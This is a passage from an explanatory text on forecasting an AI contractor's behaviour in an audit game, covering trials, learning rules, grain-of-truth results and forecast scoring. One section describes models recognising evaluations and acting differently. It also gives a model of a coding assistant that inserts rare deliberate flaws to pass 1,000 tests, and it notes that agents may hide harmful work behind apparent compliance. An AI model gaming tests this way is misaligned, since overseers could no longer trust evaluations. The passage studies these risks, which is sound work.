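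The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the client instead runs ten trials of ten consecutive jobs each, the choices within a trial may be correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, the 100 jobs provide about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 0.15 and 0.45.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

Running the same prompt a hundred times shows how much the contractor's choices vary by chance, but not whether they would change if the real work order were worded differently. Language models are often sensitive to such changes.

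In one experiment in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models cooperated less when the prompt stated how different the other player was, as a percentage, than when it gave the same information in terms of similarity. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cites studies in which wording sometimes had as large an effect as the difference between models. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends raises cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with describing it as business, although the payoffs are identical. That estimate is rough because it comes from reconstructed published rates, not a new experiment.

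Some models are less sensitive to how a game is described. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players decided how much to contribute to a common pool. Rewriting the rules as a story about a community project only changed a Llama model's average contribution from 93.5% to 94.0%, though the second figure comes from a single run.

The format of the history can matter even more. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o, an older model, choose among three routes through a road network for 40 rounds. In equilibrium all 18 take the same route, and in an earlier experiment with people, an average of 14.82 did. The agents saw either a full transcript of earlier rounds or a summary. The history reported either payoffs or regret, meaning how much more the agent would have earned on the best route that round. The table shows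 the average number of agents on the equilibrium route.

| Contents of the history | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs and the agent's own choices | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret and everyone's choices | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret and the agent's own choices | 17.52 | 17.71 |

Someone who tested these agents in only one format could have concluded that they ignore the equilibrium or that they almost always play it, depending on the format. The table's columns differ mostly in how the agents read the same record, although its rows also differ in what the agents know. Based on the transcripts, Goodyear and colleagues suspect that agents given the full chat often reacted only to the latest round.

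Averages can also hide how agents behave in individual rounds. In a version with two routes, equilibrium puts nine agents on each, and agents with full transcripts averaged almost exactly nine per route. But in a typical round, only about 15% of them took the less crowded route.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes measuring whether wording matters more when a model plays another language model than when it plays a fixed program. If the client uses its own AI agent to deal with the contractor, it should run the trials with that agent rather than a script.

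### Varying the trial

Järviniemi and colleagues offer a good design for trials. They varied 12 features of each scenario independently and at random, collected 628,653 samples, and fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour. A change that doubles the odds would raise the contractor's rate from 0.30 to 0.46, and one that halves them would lower it to 0.18.

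The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making its goals conflict with those of the people it worked for, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. A supplier could do most of this in a hidden prompt. Implying that a person would review the model's actions had a weaker and less consistent effect. This is a concern for the client because most of the forecasts so far assume that a contractor responds to the chance of an audit.

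The client can use the same approach with far fewer runs. Suppose the contractor's rate varies between plausible wordings with a standard deviation of 0.15, as it would if two equally likely wordings gave rates 30 percentage points apart. If 100 runs of one wording give a rate of 0.30, the 95% interval for the average over wordings is roughly 0 to 0.6. Splitting the 100 runs into five runs of each of 20 wordings would narrow the interval to between 0.19 and 0.41.

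This variation also limits how much weight the client should give the trials once real jobs begin. The formula for combining population data with a newcomer's record gives an average of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15 the same weight as about eight real jobs, however many trials the client has run. If the contractor then cuts corners on four of its first six real jobs, the forecast is 0.45 and the client should audit. Adding the six jobs to the 100 trials would give 0.32, and the client would wrongly keep trusting the contractor.

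### When one player can simulate the other

A contractor that knows about the trials may change its behaviour because of them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. The simulator then best-responds to that action. The other player chooses without knowing whether it has been simulated.

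In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system. If the system cooperates, she and its maker gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses her savings and the maker gains $150,000. If Alice can't simulate the system, she expects it to defect and keeps her money. If simulation costs $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates the system five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating, while the system defects 7% of the time. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and the maker $25,000.

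Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, a low enough simulation cost allows an equilibrium that is better for both players. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away, remains as long as simulation has any cost.

In the audit game, only the client gains from simulation. Suppose the client can give up c points to learn the contractor's choice before deciding whether to trust or audit. Simulating is worth 4 − 2p − c and trusting blindly is worth 4 − 4p, so the two are equal when p = c/2. With g = 5 and c = 0.2, the contractor cuts corners 10% of the time in equilibrium. The client simulates 60% of the time, as often as it audited before, because simulation has replaced the audit as the deterrent. Otherwise it trusts blindly. The client earns 3.6 points instead of 2.67, and the contractor still earns 2.

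Simulation can also do harm. In another of their examples, two people could start a business together, and one of them would then protect the profits with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, he would steal the money. The password holder expects this and refuses to start the business, which leaves both worse off. In zero-sum games, simulation can help only the simulator. In some other games, even free simulation can hurt the simulator, because it lets the simulated player commit to an action in their own favour.

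All these results assume that simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any random choice, whereas repeated trials reveal only the probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that simulation can lose all its benefit when it reveals only probabilities. In a similar trust game, Alice is willing to trust a robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time, so its owner sets the rate just above that. Alice then gains too little from trusting the robot to make studying it worthwhile, and she walks away again. Simulation does help if she can trust the robot partially, because the owner then has to raise the rate to about 88% to earn her full trust.

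The same reasoning applies to the client's trials. If the client always measures the contractor's rate and best-responds to it, a strategic contractor with g = 5 should cut corners on just under 1/3 of jobs. The client would trust it and earn about 2.67, no more than in the original equilibrium, while the contractor would earn almost 3 instead of 2. That rate would also be the hardest to distinguish from 1/3 by sampling.

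A stricter standard would help the client if the contractor believed it. If the client announced that it would audit every job by any contractor whose trial rate exceeds 10%, the contractor would do best to cut corners 10% of the time, and the client would earn 3.6. But to carry out this threat, the client would have to audit a contractor with a trial rate of 20%, even though it would earn more by trusting that contractor. The simulation papers rule out such threats by assuming that the simulator always best-responds.

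### When the counterpart recognises a trial

A supplier might let the client test one agent and then send another. Even if the client tests the right agent, the trial is informative only if the agent behaves as it would on a real job, and recent reports give reason to doubt that it will. Järviniemi and colleagues found that some models, most often the newest Claude models in the study, visibly recognised their scenarios as tests, and they warn that their results may not carry over to real use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which cites a 2026 Anthropic report, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

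It is less clear how much recognising a test changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work by Anthropic in which making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to say it was being tested increased misbehaviour in some scenarios. The client also can't rely on a model to say when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied distinguished tests from ordinary use better than chance.

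A simple correction shows what this could do to the forecast. Suppose the contractor complies whenever it thinks a job is a trial. If it recognises a share s of the trials and mistakes a share f of real jobs for trials, then

real rate = trial rate × (1 − f)/(1 − s)

If s is 0.1 and f is 0, a trial rate of 0.30 implies a real rate of 1/3, exactly the client's threshold. Raising s to 0.5 makes the implied real rate 0.60. More trials would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The trial rate could also overstate the real rate if the contractor is careless in trials because nothing depends on them.

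In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and deploys it for 10,000 tasks if it finds no deliberate flaws. The company initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. If a dishonest assistant inserted flaws at a constant rate of 1%, passing every test would reduce the chance that it is dishonest to less than 1 in 20,000.

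A strategic assistant that can't tell tests from real tasks, and gains only from flaws it inserts after deployment, would do best to insert them in about one in 1,000 tasks. It would have a 37% chance of passing the tests and would then insert about ten flaws. If it could always recognise a test, it would pass every time and the results would be uninformative. The same can happen if it recognises real tasks only sometimes, because its best strategy may be to comply until it is sure. More tests would then make no difference. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues present these as simplified models, not as estimates for existing systems.

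### Comparing trials with real jobs

The most direct check is to rerun real jobs as trials when the client already knows their outcome. Because the jobs are the same, a lower rate of corner-cutting in the trials can't come from easier work. The client should use jobs it audited at random, since those it chose deliberately probably looked suspicious. It also has to use the same version of the contractor with the same history.

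Small samples can easily miss a moderate difference between behaviour in trials and on real jobs. If the contractor cuts corners in 30% of trials and on 45% of real jobs, the client needs about 160 independent observations of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Before it has observed that many real jobs, the client can compare more and less realistic trials. If the contractor cuts corners more often as the trials become more realistic, the rate on real jobs is probably higher still.

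The client should make these comparisons separately for the jobs on which the contractor has the most to gain, because a strategic contractor might behave differently only on those jobs. The comparisons also include only the corner-cutting that the client can detect. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an agent may prefer harmful work that looks like compliance, and neither trials nor audits would reveal it.

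## Forecasting a counterpart that learns from the interaction

A trial with a fresh copy shows how the contractor behaves before it has any experience of the client. On real jobs, the supplier may add a log of earlier jobs to the contractor's prompt or train the model further on the results. The contractor's choices then depend on what the client has done so far. The client uses its forecast to decide whether to audit, and each audit changes what the contractor does next.

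An agent that learns can still be predictable. Kang (2026) points out in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that an agent whose prior, updating method and decision method are fixed follows a single rule that maps histories to actions, however much its actions change. A client that knew this rule and what the contractor had seen could forecast the contractor's actions on each job as well as if the contractor never learned.

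### Three learning rules

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) fitted three learning rules to the choices of people and language models. In the audit game, the rules work as follows.

Reinforcement learning keeps a value V for each action and updates only the value of the action just taken:

V(a) ← V(a) + η × (payoff received − V(a))

Here η is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The contractor learns only from the payoffs of its past actions and does not model the client.

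Fictitious play keeps an estimate q of the probability of an audit. If d is 1 after an audit and 0 otherwise, then

q ← q + η × (d − q)

and the contractor responds to the new q. The contractor that estimated the audit rate as (audits + 1)/(jobs + 2) was a fictitious player whose learning rate fell as it gained experience.

Influence learning adds a term for the contractor's own effect on the client:

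q ← q + η × (d − q) + κ × (c − p̂)

where c is 1 if the contractor cut corners and 0 if it complied, p̂ is the rate of corner-cutting it thinks the client expected, and κ is the weight it gives to the client's reaction. A contractor that has just surprised the client by cutting corners expects more audits. It works out p̂ by asking which expectation would explain an audit rate of q. If it thinks the client makes a logit response with precision β, then p̂ = (1 + ln(q/(1 − q))/β)/3. With κ = 0 the rule reduces to fictitious play.

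Suppose g = 5, the contractor starts with q = 0.5, and a reinforcement learner starts with the matching values of 2.5 for cutting corners and 2 for complying. With η = 0.3, κ = 0.1 and a logit response of precision 1, the probability that it cuts corners on the next job is:

| Last job | Reinforcement learning | Fictitious play | Influence learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, cut corners | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
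| Trusted, complied | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Audited, cut corners | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Audited, complied | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Reinforcement learning and fictitious play give the same forecast after the contractor cuts corners. Their forecasts differ after it complies, provided it learns whether the client audited the job. A fictitious player uses that information to update its estimate of how often the client audits, while a reinforcement learner uses only its own payoff, which it already knew would be 2. These jobs are therefore the most useful for telling the two rules apart.

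### Why accurate forecasts are not enough

The client earned fewer points than it could have against the reactive contractor because it decided job by job, and the same happens here, even with perfect forecasts. If the contractor uses fictitious play with these settings and the client applies the one-third rule to each job, the client settles into a repeating cycle of auditing two jobs and trusting the third. The contractor cuts corners on the three jobs with probabilities 0.57, 0.40 and 0.29, and the client earns an average of 2.62 points.

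Auditing every job would teach the contractor to expect audits, so corner-cutting would fall to 0.12 and the client would earn 2.88. Trusting the contractor on the third job gains the client 0.12 points on that job, but it lowers the contractor's estimate of the audit rate, and the client loses more than 0.12 points over the next two jobs.

The client could make this calculation because it learned nothing. If both sides learn, each tries to predict a rule that depends on the other's predictions.

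### When two learners come to predict each other

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published the main positive result in 1993. Their players know their own payoffs and play the same game again and again. Each has a prior over the strategies the other might use for the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule, and best-responds to it. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategy that the other player actually uses. (The exact condition is slightly weaker. It requires only that nothing that can happen in actual play has a prior probability of zero.)

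If both priors meet this condition, the players' forecasts of future play become accurate, and their behaviour approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players need not start with a common prior or know each other's beliefs. Their forecasts may remain wrong about situations that never arise.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player's prior covers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever". The best response to any such prior is another strategy of the same form, so both priors contain a grain of truth. In the long run the players either cooperate forever or defect forever.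 If the priors also cover tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may not be among the strategies they cover, so a grain of truth is no longer guaranteed.

Even when the theorem applies, the forecast can remain vague, because repeated games usually have many equilibria. Suppose the client always trusts, the contractor cuts corners on a scheduled fraction x of jobs, and after any departure from the schedule both play the one-shot equilibrium forever. That equilibrium pays the client 2.67 and the contractor 2. Under the schedule, the client earns an average of 4 − 4x and the contractor 2 + 3x. If both are patient enough, every x between 0 and 1/3 gives an equilibrium. A client that knew only that play would approach some equilibrium could not tell whether to forecast that the contractor would cut corners on 5% of jobs or 30%.

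### Why a grain of truth is hard to have

A player's best response often must be more complicated than any strategy its prior covers. In papers from 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar showed more generally that a prior covering a wide enough variety of strategies will usually leave out the ones that optimising players use.

A simplified version of the problem arises in matching pennies. Suppose the matcher, the player who wants the coins to match, has a prior over a list of rules the other player might follow, none of which randomise, and always plays the side it thinks the other player will choose. The other player, a spoiler, works out what the matcher is about to do and plays the opposite. The spoiler's rule never randomises either. Could it be on the matcher's list?

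Suppose the spoiler's rule is on the matcher's list, with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. The spoiler wins every round, so the matcher must have given the spoiler's actual move a probability of at most 1/2 each time. Updating by Bayes' theorem therefore at least doubles the probability of the spoiler's rule after each loss. That probability is above 0.5 after nine losses, and a tenth would push it above 1, which is impossible. The matcher can therefore lose at most nine times, which contradicts the spoiler winning every round. The same contradiction follows from any positive prior, so the rule can't be on the list. Adding it would change the matcher's behaviour and so create a new spoiler.

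The spoiler isn't an exotic opponent. Any player that had learned to predict the matcher would behave like this.

The spoiler can't anticipate a random choice, but a player that maximises its expected payoff is willing to randomise only when its forecast makes it exactly indifferent between its options. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that, because of this restriction, perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other in some games, whatever learning rule they use. The forecast differs substantially from the true probability in a lasting share of rounds.

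In the audit game, a contractor with g = 5 is indifferent only if it expects audits with probability exactly 0.6, while one with g = 5.5 is indifferent at about 0.64. A client that doesn't know g can't be sure of keeping the contractor indifferent. If the contractor isn't indifferent, it takes the action it prefers, the client notices and changes its policy, and the contractor's old behaviour no longer predicts its new behaviour.

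A contractor that can run a copy of the client's audit policy, like the one considered earlier, can exploit a client that keeps learning. Suppose the client updates its forecast f by f ← f + 0.3 × (c − f) and audits whenever f is above 1/3. Play settles into a cycle of eight jobs in which the client trusts the contractor on three of them, and the contractor cuts corners on exactly those three. The client earns 1.88 points per job, less than the 2.67 it would earn in the one-shot equilibrium.

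### Priors that include other learners

Leike and colleagues solved part of the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about one another. A program can use the oracle to check whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program being checked may also query the oracle, perhaps about the program checking it. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return a random answer.

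This freedom to randomise removes the contradiction. For example, a program could query an oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, and then produce the other. Any definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers by a fair coin toss, both outputs are equally likely and neither answer is wrong. Similarly, the spoiler in matching pennies can learn the matcher's probabilities but not the result of the matcher's coin toss.

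Leike and colleagues use the oracle to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to suitable priors over the class. They also show that a computer can approximate one such oracle, with answers that eventually become as accurate as one likes, but the program cannot determine when it has run long enough.

The 2016 paper focused on players who don't know what game they are in. Ordinary Bayesian players can then play badly even with a grain of truth. In one example, two players repeat matching pennies without knowing the rules. One plays heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. Each could do better, but each has a prior under which any change of behaviour would almost certainly reduce its payoff to zero forever, so neither ever experiments to find out.

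Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The random draws make the players experiment enough that their play converges to an approximate equilibrium.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one. Bayesian players with beliefs over this class approach an approximate equilibrium in any known, infinitely repeated game. Mixed equilibria can arise even though the players don't have to randomise.

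These proofs show that the grain of truth condition is consistent for a very rich class of strategies, but they do little to justify an equilibrium forecast for a real contractor. They require all players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs about each other. The proofs therefore assume something close to common knowledge. They also put no limit on how long convergence takes, so a client with 50 jobs left can't rely on it happening in time.

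*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, which changes what the players converge to. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, it can reason that the copy will make the same choice and therefore cooperate, even though the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game is for both to defect.

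Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. They use reflective oracles to provide the grain of truth, so the same practical objections apply. Their result still matters to a client whose purchasing agent runs on the same model as the contractor, because two such agents need not end up in a Nash equilibrium even if they learn to predict each other perfectly.

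### The claim for language models

Kang argues that reasoning language models can reach equilibrium under weaker conditions. Kalai and Lehrer's players always best-respond to their full beliefs. Kang's agents resemble Thompson samplers: each draws one hypothesis about the other's strategy and best-responds to that. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the agent loses at most

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

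compared with best-responding to all its beliefs, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. D is the probability that two independent draws would differ. For the client that gave its three contractor types probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79, D is 0.34. As one hypothesis comes to dominate, D approaches zero and the agent behaves more and more like a best responder.

The proof for these agents requires three things: a finite list of hypotheses must include the other player's true strategy, the evidence must eventually eliminate every hypothesis that would call for a different response, and the agent must carry out the plan it has chosen. The first requirement is again the grain of truth, which Kang assumes and, in the experiments, supplies through a menu of strategies.

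Kang's theorem also excludes games in which every player would get less by openly committing to its best single action than the lowest payoff the other side could force on it. Matching pennies is excluded because each player gets 0 by committing, while the lowest payoff the other side could force is 1/2. Kang describes the restriction as excluding games without an equilibrium in definite actions, but that is too broad. The audit game has no such equilibrium and still qualifies, because a client that commits to auditing gets 3 and the contractor can't force its payoff below 2.

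The experiments used copies of one small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, playing each other in five games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a market in which sellers may offer poor goods. In the first version, the model chose directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it had to predict its opponent's next move before choosing. In the third, it picked a strategy from the menu to describe its opponent, and a program simulated possible replies and selected the best. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched each target, as a range across the five games.

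| Version | Any listed equilibrium action | Cooperative equilibrium | Cooperative equilibrium, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 0% in one game, 100% in four | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| Predict, then choose | 100% | 0% | 0% to 15% |
| Pick a strategy, then simulate | 100% | 99.5% to 100% | 73% to 79% |

In the last two columns, the prompt described the cooperative equilibrium and told the agents to expect the other side to follow it. The results show that a model with the right menu, a strong hint and a simulator can carry out a long-term plan. They don't show that an unaided model would find the plan, or that two agents from different suppliers would share a menu. The middle row may be the most useful for forecasting. Agents that looked only one move ahead reached a single-round equilibrium, but when they knew the payoffs, they never sustained cooperation, even with the hint.

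### What no-regret learning guarantees

A weaker assumption gives a weaker but more dependable forecast. If both players' average regret falls to zero, their long-run play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Let z(d, a) be the long-run share of jobs on which the client takes action d and the contractor takes a. This record is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every fixed action a′,

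Σ z(d, a) × U(d, a) ≥ Σ z(d, a) × U(d, a′)

and the same holds for the client. In other words, neither side would have done better by taking one action throughout. The result requires no priors, and neither side needs to know the other's payoffs.

Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other patterns. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both play rock, then both play paper, then both play scissors, and repeat this cycle forever, tying every round. Any fixed move would win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie a third, so neither player has any regret, although either could win every round by anticipating the next move. In the long run, each move is played exactly 1/3 of the time, as in equilibrium, but giving each move a probability of 1/3 would be a very poor forecast for any single round.

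The audit game allows much less variety. Each player has only two actions, so a player that always took one of them would have acted differently only on the jobs where it took the other. This makes the no-regret conditions the same as those for an ordinary correlated equilibrium, and the audit game has only one such equilibrium. If the client and the contractor both have vanishing regret, then in the long run the contractor must cut corners on 1/3 of jobs and the client must audit 60% of all jobs.

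Both sides have to meet the condition, so a client that keeps to a poor policy can't expect equilibrium averages from the contractor. In the record of 100 jobs from which the client estimated g, the contractor's average regret was only about 0.07 points, yet it cut corners 70% of the time. The client earned 1.7 points per job, when always auditing would have earned 2.3.

### Learning rules fitted to language models

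Sohail and colleagues tested the three learning rules in a game much like the audit game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that used influence learning. People and four language models played the employee for 150 rounds. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, saw the last ten rounds before each choice. Under a second prompt, three of the models also had to predict the employer's move before choosing.

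The researchers compared each rule with a "mixed-equilibrium reference", which gives each player a constant probability of working. The name is slightly misleading because they fitted the constant to each player instead of using the equilibrium value of 50%. GPT-5 and the human players worked in about 34% of rounds, and DeepSeek worked in 1.4% under the ordinary prompt.

The last two columns below show the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each forecast gave to the player's actual choices. These values are approximate, calculated from the published fit scores and numbers of rounds. Guessing would give 0.50.

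| Player | Best learning rule | With that rule | With a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | Influence | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Influence | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | Fictitious play | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None beat the constant rate | – | – |
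| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | Influence | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Asking for a prediction changed the best-fitting learning rule for all three models that received both prompts. A supplier could add such an instruction to a hidden prompt, so a client can't infer the learning rule from the model's name. The instruction also raised every model's earnings, though only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. Gemini's predictions were worse than chance.

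When the models predicted first, the learning rules improved the forecasts a great deal for DeepSeek and Gemini but only slightly for GPT-5. Under the ordinary prompt, assuming a constant rate worked as well as the learning rules, or nearly as well, for all three models. DeepSeek, for instance, almost always shirked, so a forecaster who noticed this had little left to learn.

A rule that predicts the next choice well can still give bad forecasts further ahead. Sohail and colleagues simulated whole games from the best-fitting rules. Under reinforcement learning, the simulated DeepSeek worked in 66% of rounds, compared with 1.4% in the real games, and the simulated GPT-4.1 worked in 59%, compared with 4.8%. The rule had predicted DeepSeek's next choice well because it was given the real history of shirking before each choice, and the simulation drifted towards work without that history. Influence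 learning reproduced GPT-5's rate of working and its earnings, but had it switching actions in 43% of rounds instead of 53%.

In the study's other game, rock-paper-scissors, the opponents were programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. People did slightly worse against deeper reasoners and DeepSeek did much worse, but GPT-5 did better. In the rule that best fitted GPT-5's play, the player simulates opponents of increasing depth and adjusts its confidence in each level. By contrast, none of the programs that Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues found for GPT-5.1 and other models in the same game represented the opponent as modelling the player. The two studies used different opponents, prompts and candidate rules, so comparing them doesn't establish how deeply these models reason about a learning opponent. The evidence that adaptation caused higher scores is also weak, because players who adapted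 correctly more often did not earn significantly more.

### Prices above the competitive level

Learning agents can settle on behavior far from the one-shot equilibrium. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others retaliated for a while and then gradually returned to high prices. A price forecast based on the one-shot equilibrium would have been too low.

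Kang cites a study of German petrol stations that associated pricing algorithms with higher margins in concentrated markets. Kang also cites a 2024 study by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, in which language-model agents reached prices above the competitive level. Outcomes with language-model agents depend on how the prompt is worded and whether the agents can communicate. High prices alone don't prove that the agents have learned to cooperate, because software that reacts quickly to rivals can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

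One of Kang's five games is a pricing game in which two firms choose between a regular price, a promotion and a price war. In a single round, both promote. In the cooperative equilibrium, they take turns promoting, and a firm that promotes out of turn sets off a two-round price war. When the payoffs were known and the prompt included the cooperative plan, the agents that simulated long-term strategies took turns in all of the last rounds, and the others never did. A firm forecasting a rival's prices therefore needs to know how far ahead the rival plans as well as how it learns.

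### Steering another agent's learning

An agent that understands how another learns can choose its actions partly to influence what the other learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The client did this in a simple form when it audited every job to lower the contractor's rate of corner-cutting, and so did the contractor when it exploited the client's forecasting rule.

Until recently, most of this research used small purpose-built learners. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Segura, Hailes and Musolesi extended it to language models. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, their trained agents steered other learning agents into outcomes that favoured the trained agents. In games where the players' interests were more closely aligned, the trained agents improved results for both sides.

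Meulemans and colleagues point out a weakness in many shaping methods, which implicitly assume that the other agent isn't trying to shape its counterpart too. A client that makes this assumption may take a contractor's good behaviour as proof that its audits are working, when the contractor is complying to reduce future audits. Random audits, which also defend against a contractor that remembers schedules, help here, as does keeping the forecasting rule private.

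### Forecasting a learner in practice

The client should first find out whether the contractor can learn. An agent that starts each job with an empty history can't respond to earlier audits unless its supplier keeps records or updates the model. If the contractor sees only its last ten jobs, the client can leave older ones out of the calculation.

The contractor's response to a run of audits helps distinguish between types. The reactive type in the earlier example went from a 0.90 chance of cutting corners to 0.10 after a single audit. A fictitious player with η = 0.3 would go from 0.78 to 0.57, 0.40 and 0.29 over three audits. A contractor with a constant rate wouldn't respond.

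Before relying on a learning rule, the client should also check that it forecasts new jobs better than a constant rate. If influence learning kept the average advantage it had for GPT-5, the odds in its favour would grow tenfold in about 30 jobs. For fictitious play with DeepSeek predicting first, it would take seven or eight jobs. For the human players, it would take nearly 400, so a client with a contractor like them might as well use the constant rate.

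To forecast further ahead, the client can simulate how the contractor would learn under each audit policy it is considering. Suppose the client raises the audit rate from 40% to 80% without announcing it, and the contractor is a fictitious player with learning rate η = 0.3 and precision 1. If we treat the audits as arriving at their average rate, the probability of corner-cutting falls from 0.73 to 0.42 after three jobs and 0.30 after seven, and eventually approaches 0.27. With η = 0.05, the fall to 0.30 would take more than 40 jobs, so the client needs at least a rough estimate of the learning rate before deciding how long to wait.

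The client should simulate several plausible learning rules and stop relying on the forecast once the rules lead to different recommended actions. It should also start each simulation from an early part of the record and check that the result resembles the later part. This check would have revealed the flaws in the reinforcement-learning model of DeepSeek, which looked accurate when tested one round at a time.

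Forecasts of single jobs work best when the contractor learns slowly or cannot know how the client will respond. When both sides adapt quickly and each gains by surprising the other, the client should instead forecast averages over many jobs, which it can use to set an audit budget or decide whether to renew the contract. If both sides are doing about as well as their best fixed action would have done, the equilibrium figures of 1/3 and 60% are a reasonable long-run forecast, even when no single job is near equilibrium. A client whose own record shows large regret should change its audit policy before trusting those averages.

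## Scoring the forecast and acting on it

By now the client may have several forecasts for the same contractor, and they will rarely match. It can compare them by writing each one down before a job and scoring it afterwards. The client can use the scores to decide which forecast to prefer, but it must still decide how much to risk on a forecast that could be wrong.

### Scores and baselines

Let f be the forecast probability of corner-cutting, and let y be 1 if the contractor cut corners and 0 if it complied. The Brier score, which Gomez and colleagues used to judge people's forecasts, is (f − y)². The other common score, the logarithmic score, is −ln f if y = 1 and −ln(1 − f) if y = 0. For both scores, a lower average is better.

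If the client believes the true probability is p, both give it the best expected score for reporting p. For the Brier score, a forecast f has an expected value of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from the contractor's own randomness, which no forecaster can remove, and the second comes from the forecaster's error.

As a mistaken forecast becomes more confident, the logarithmic score rises much faster than the Brier score. If the contractor cuts corners after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. If the forecast was 0.001 instead, the Brier score hardly changes, but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9. With a forecast of zero, the logarithmic score is infinite.

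A score means little without something to compare it with. A forecast should have to beat three baselines on the same jobs:

- uniform chance, which gives each of n actions a probability of 1/n
- the counterpart's past frequencies
- the equilibrium forecast

Xie and colleagues used the first two in their hide-and-seek experiments. The third needs no record of the counterpart, so a client that can't beat it has gained nothing from its extra work.

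Suppose the contractor cuts corners on six of ten jobs, in the order cut, cut, comply, cut, comply, cut, cut, comply, cut, comply. Before each job, the client puts the probability of cutting corners at 0.54, based on the wide ranges it first assigned to the contractor's payoff and beliefs. The client has no record from before these jobs, so its past-frequency baseline is (cuts + 1)/(jobs + 2), counting the jobs completed so far.

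| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, 0.54 | 0.244 | 0.680 |
| Coin flip, 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Past frequency | 0.286 | 0.775 |
| Equilibrium, 1/3 | 0.311 | 0.821 |

The past frequency does worse than a coin flip over these ten jobs because its estimates are based on so few observations. Even the best constant forecast in hindsight, 0.60, has a Brier score of 0.240.

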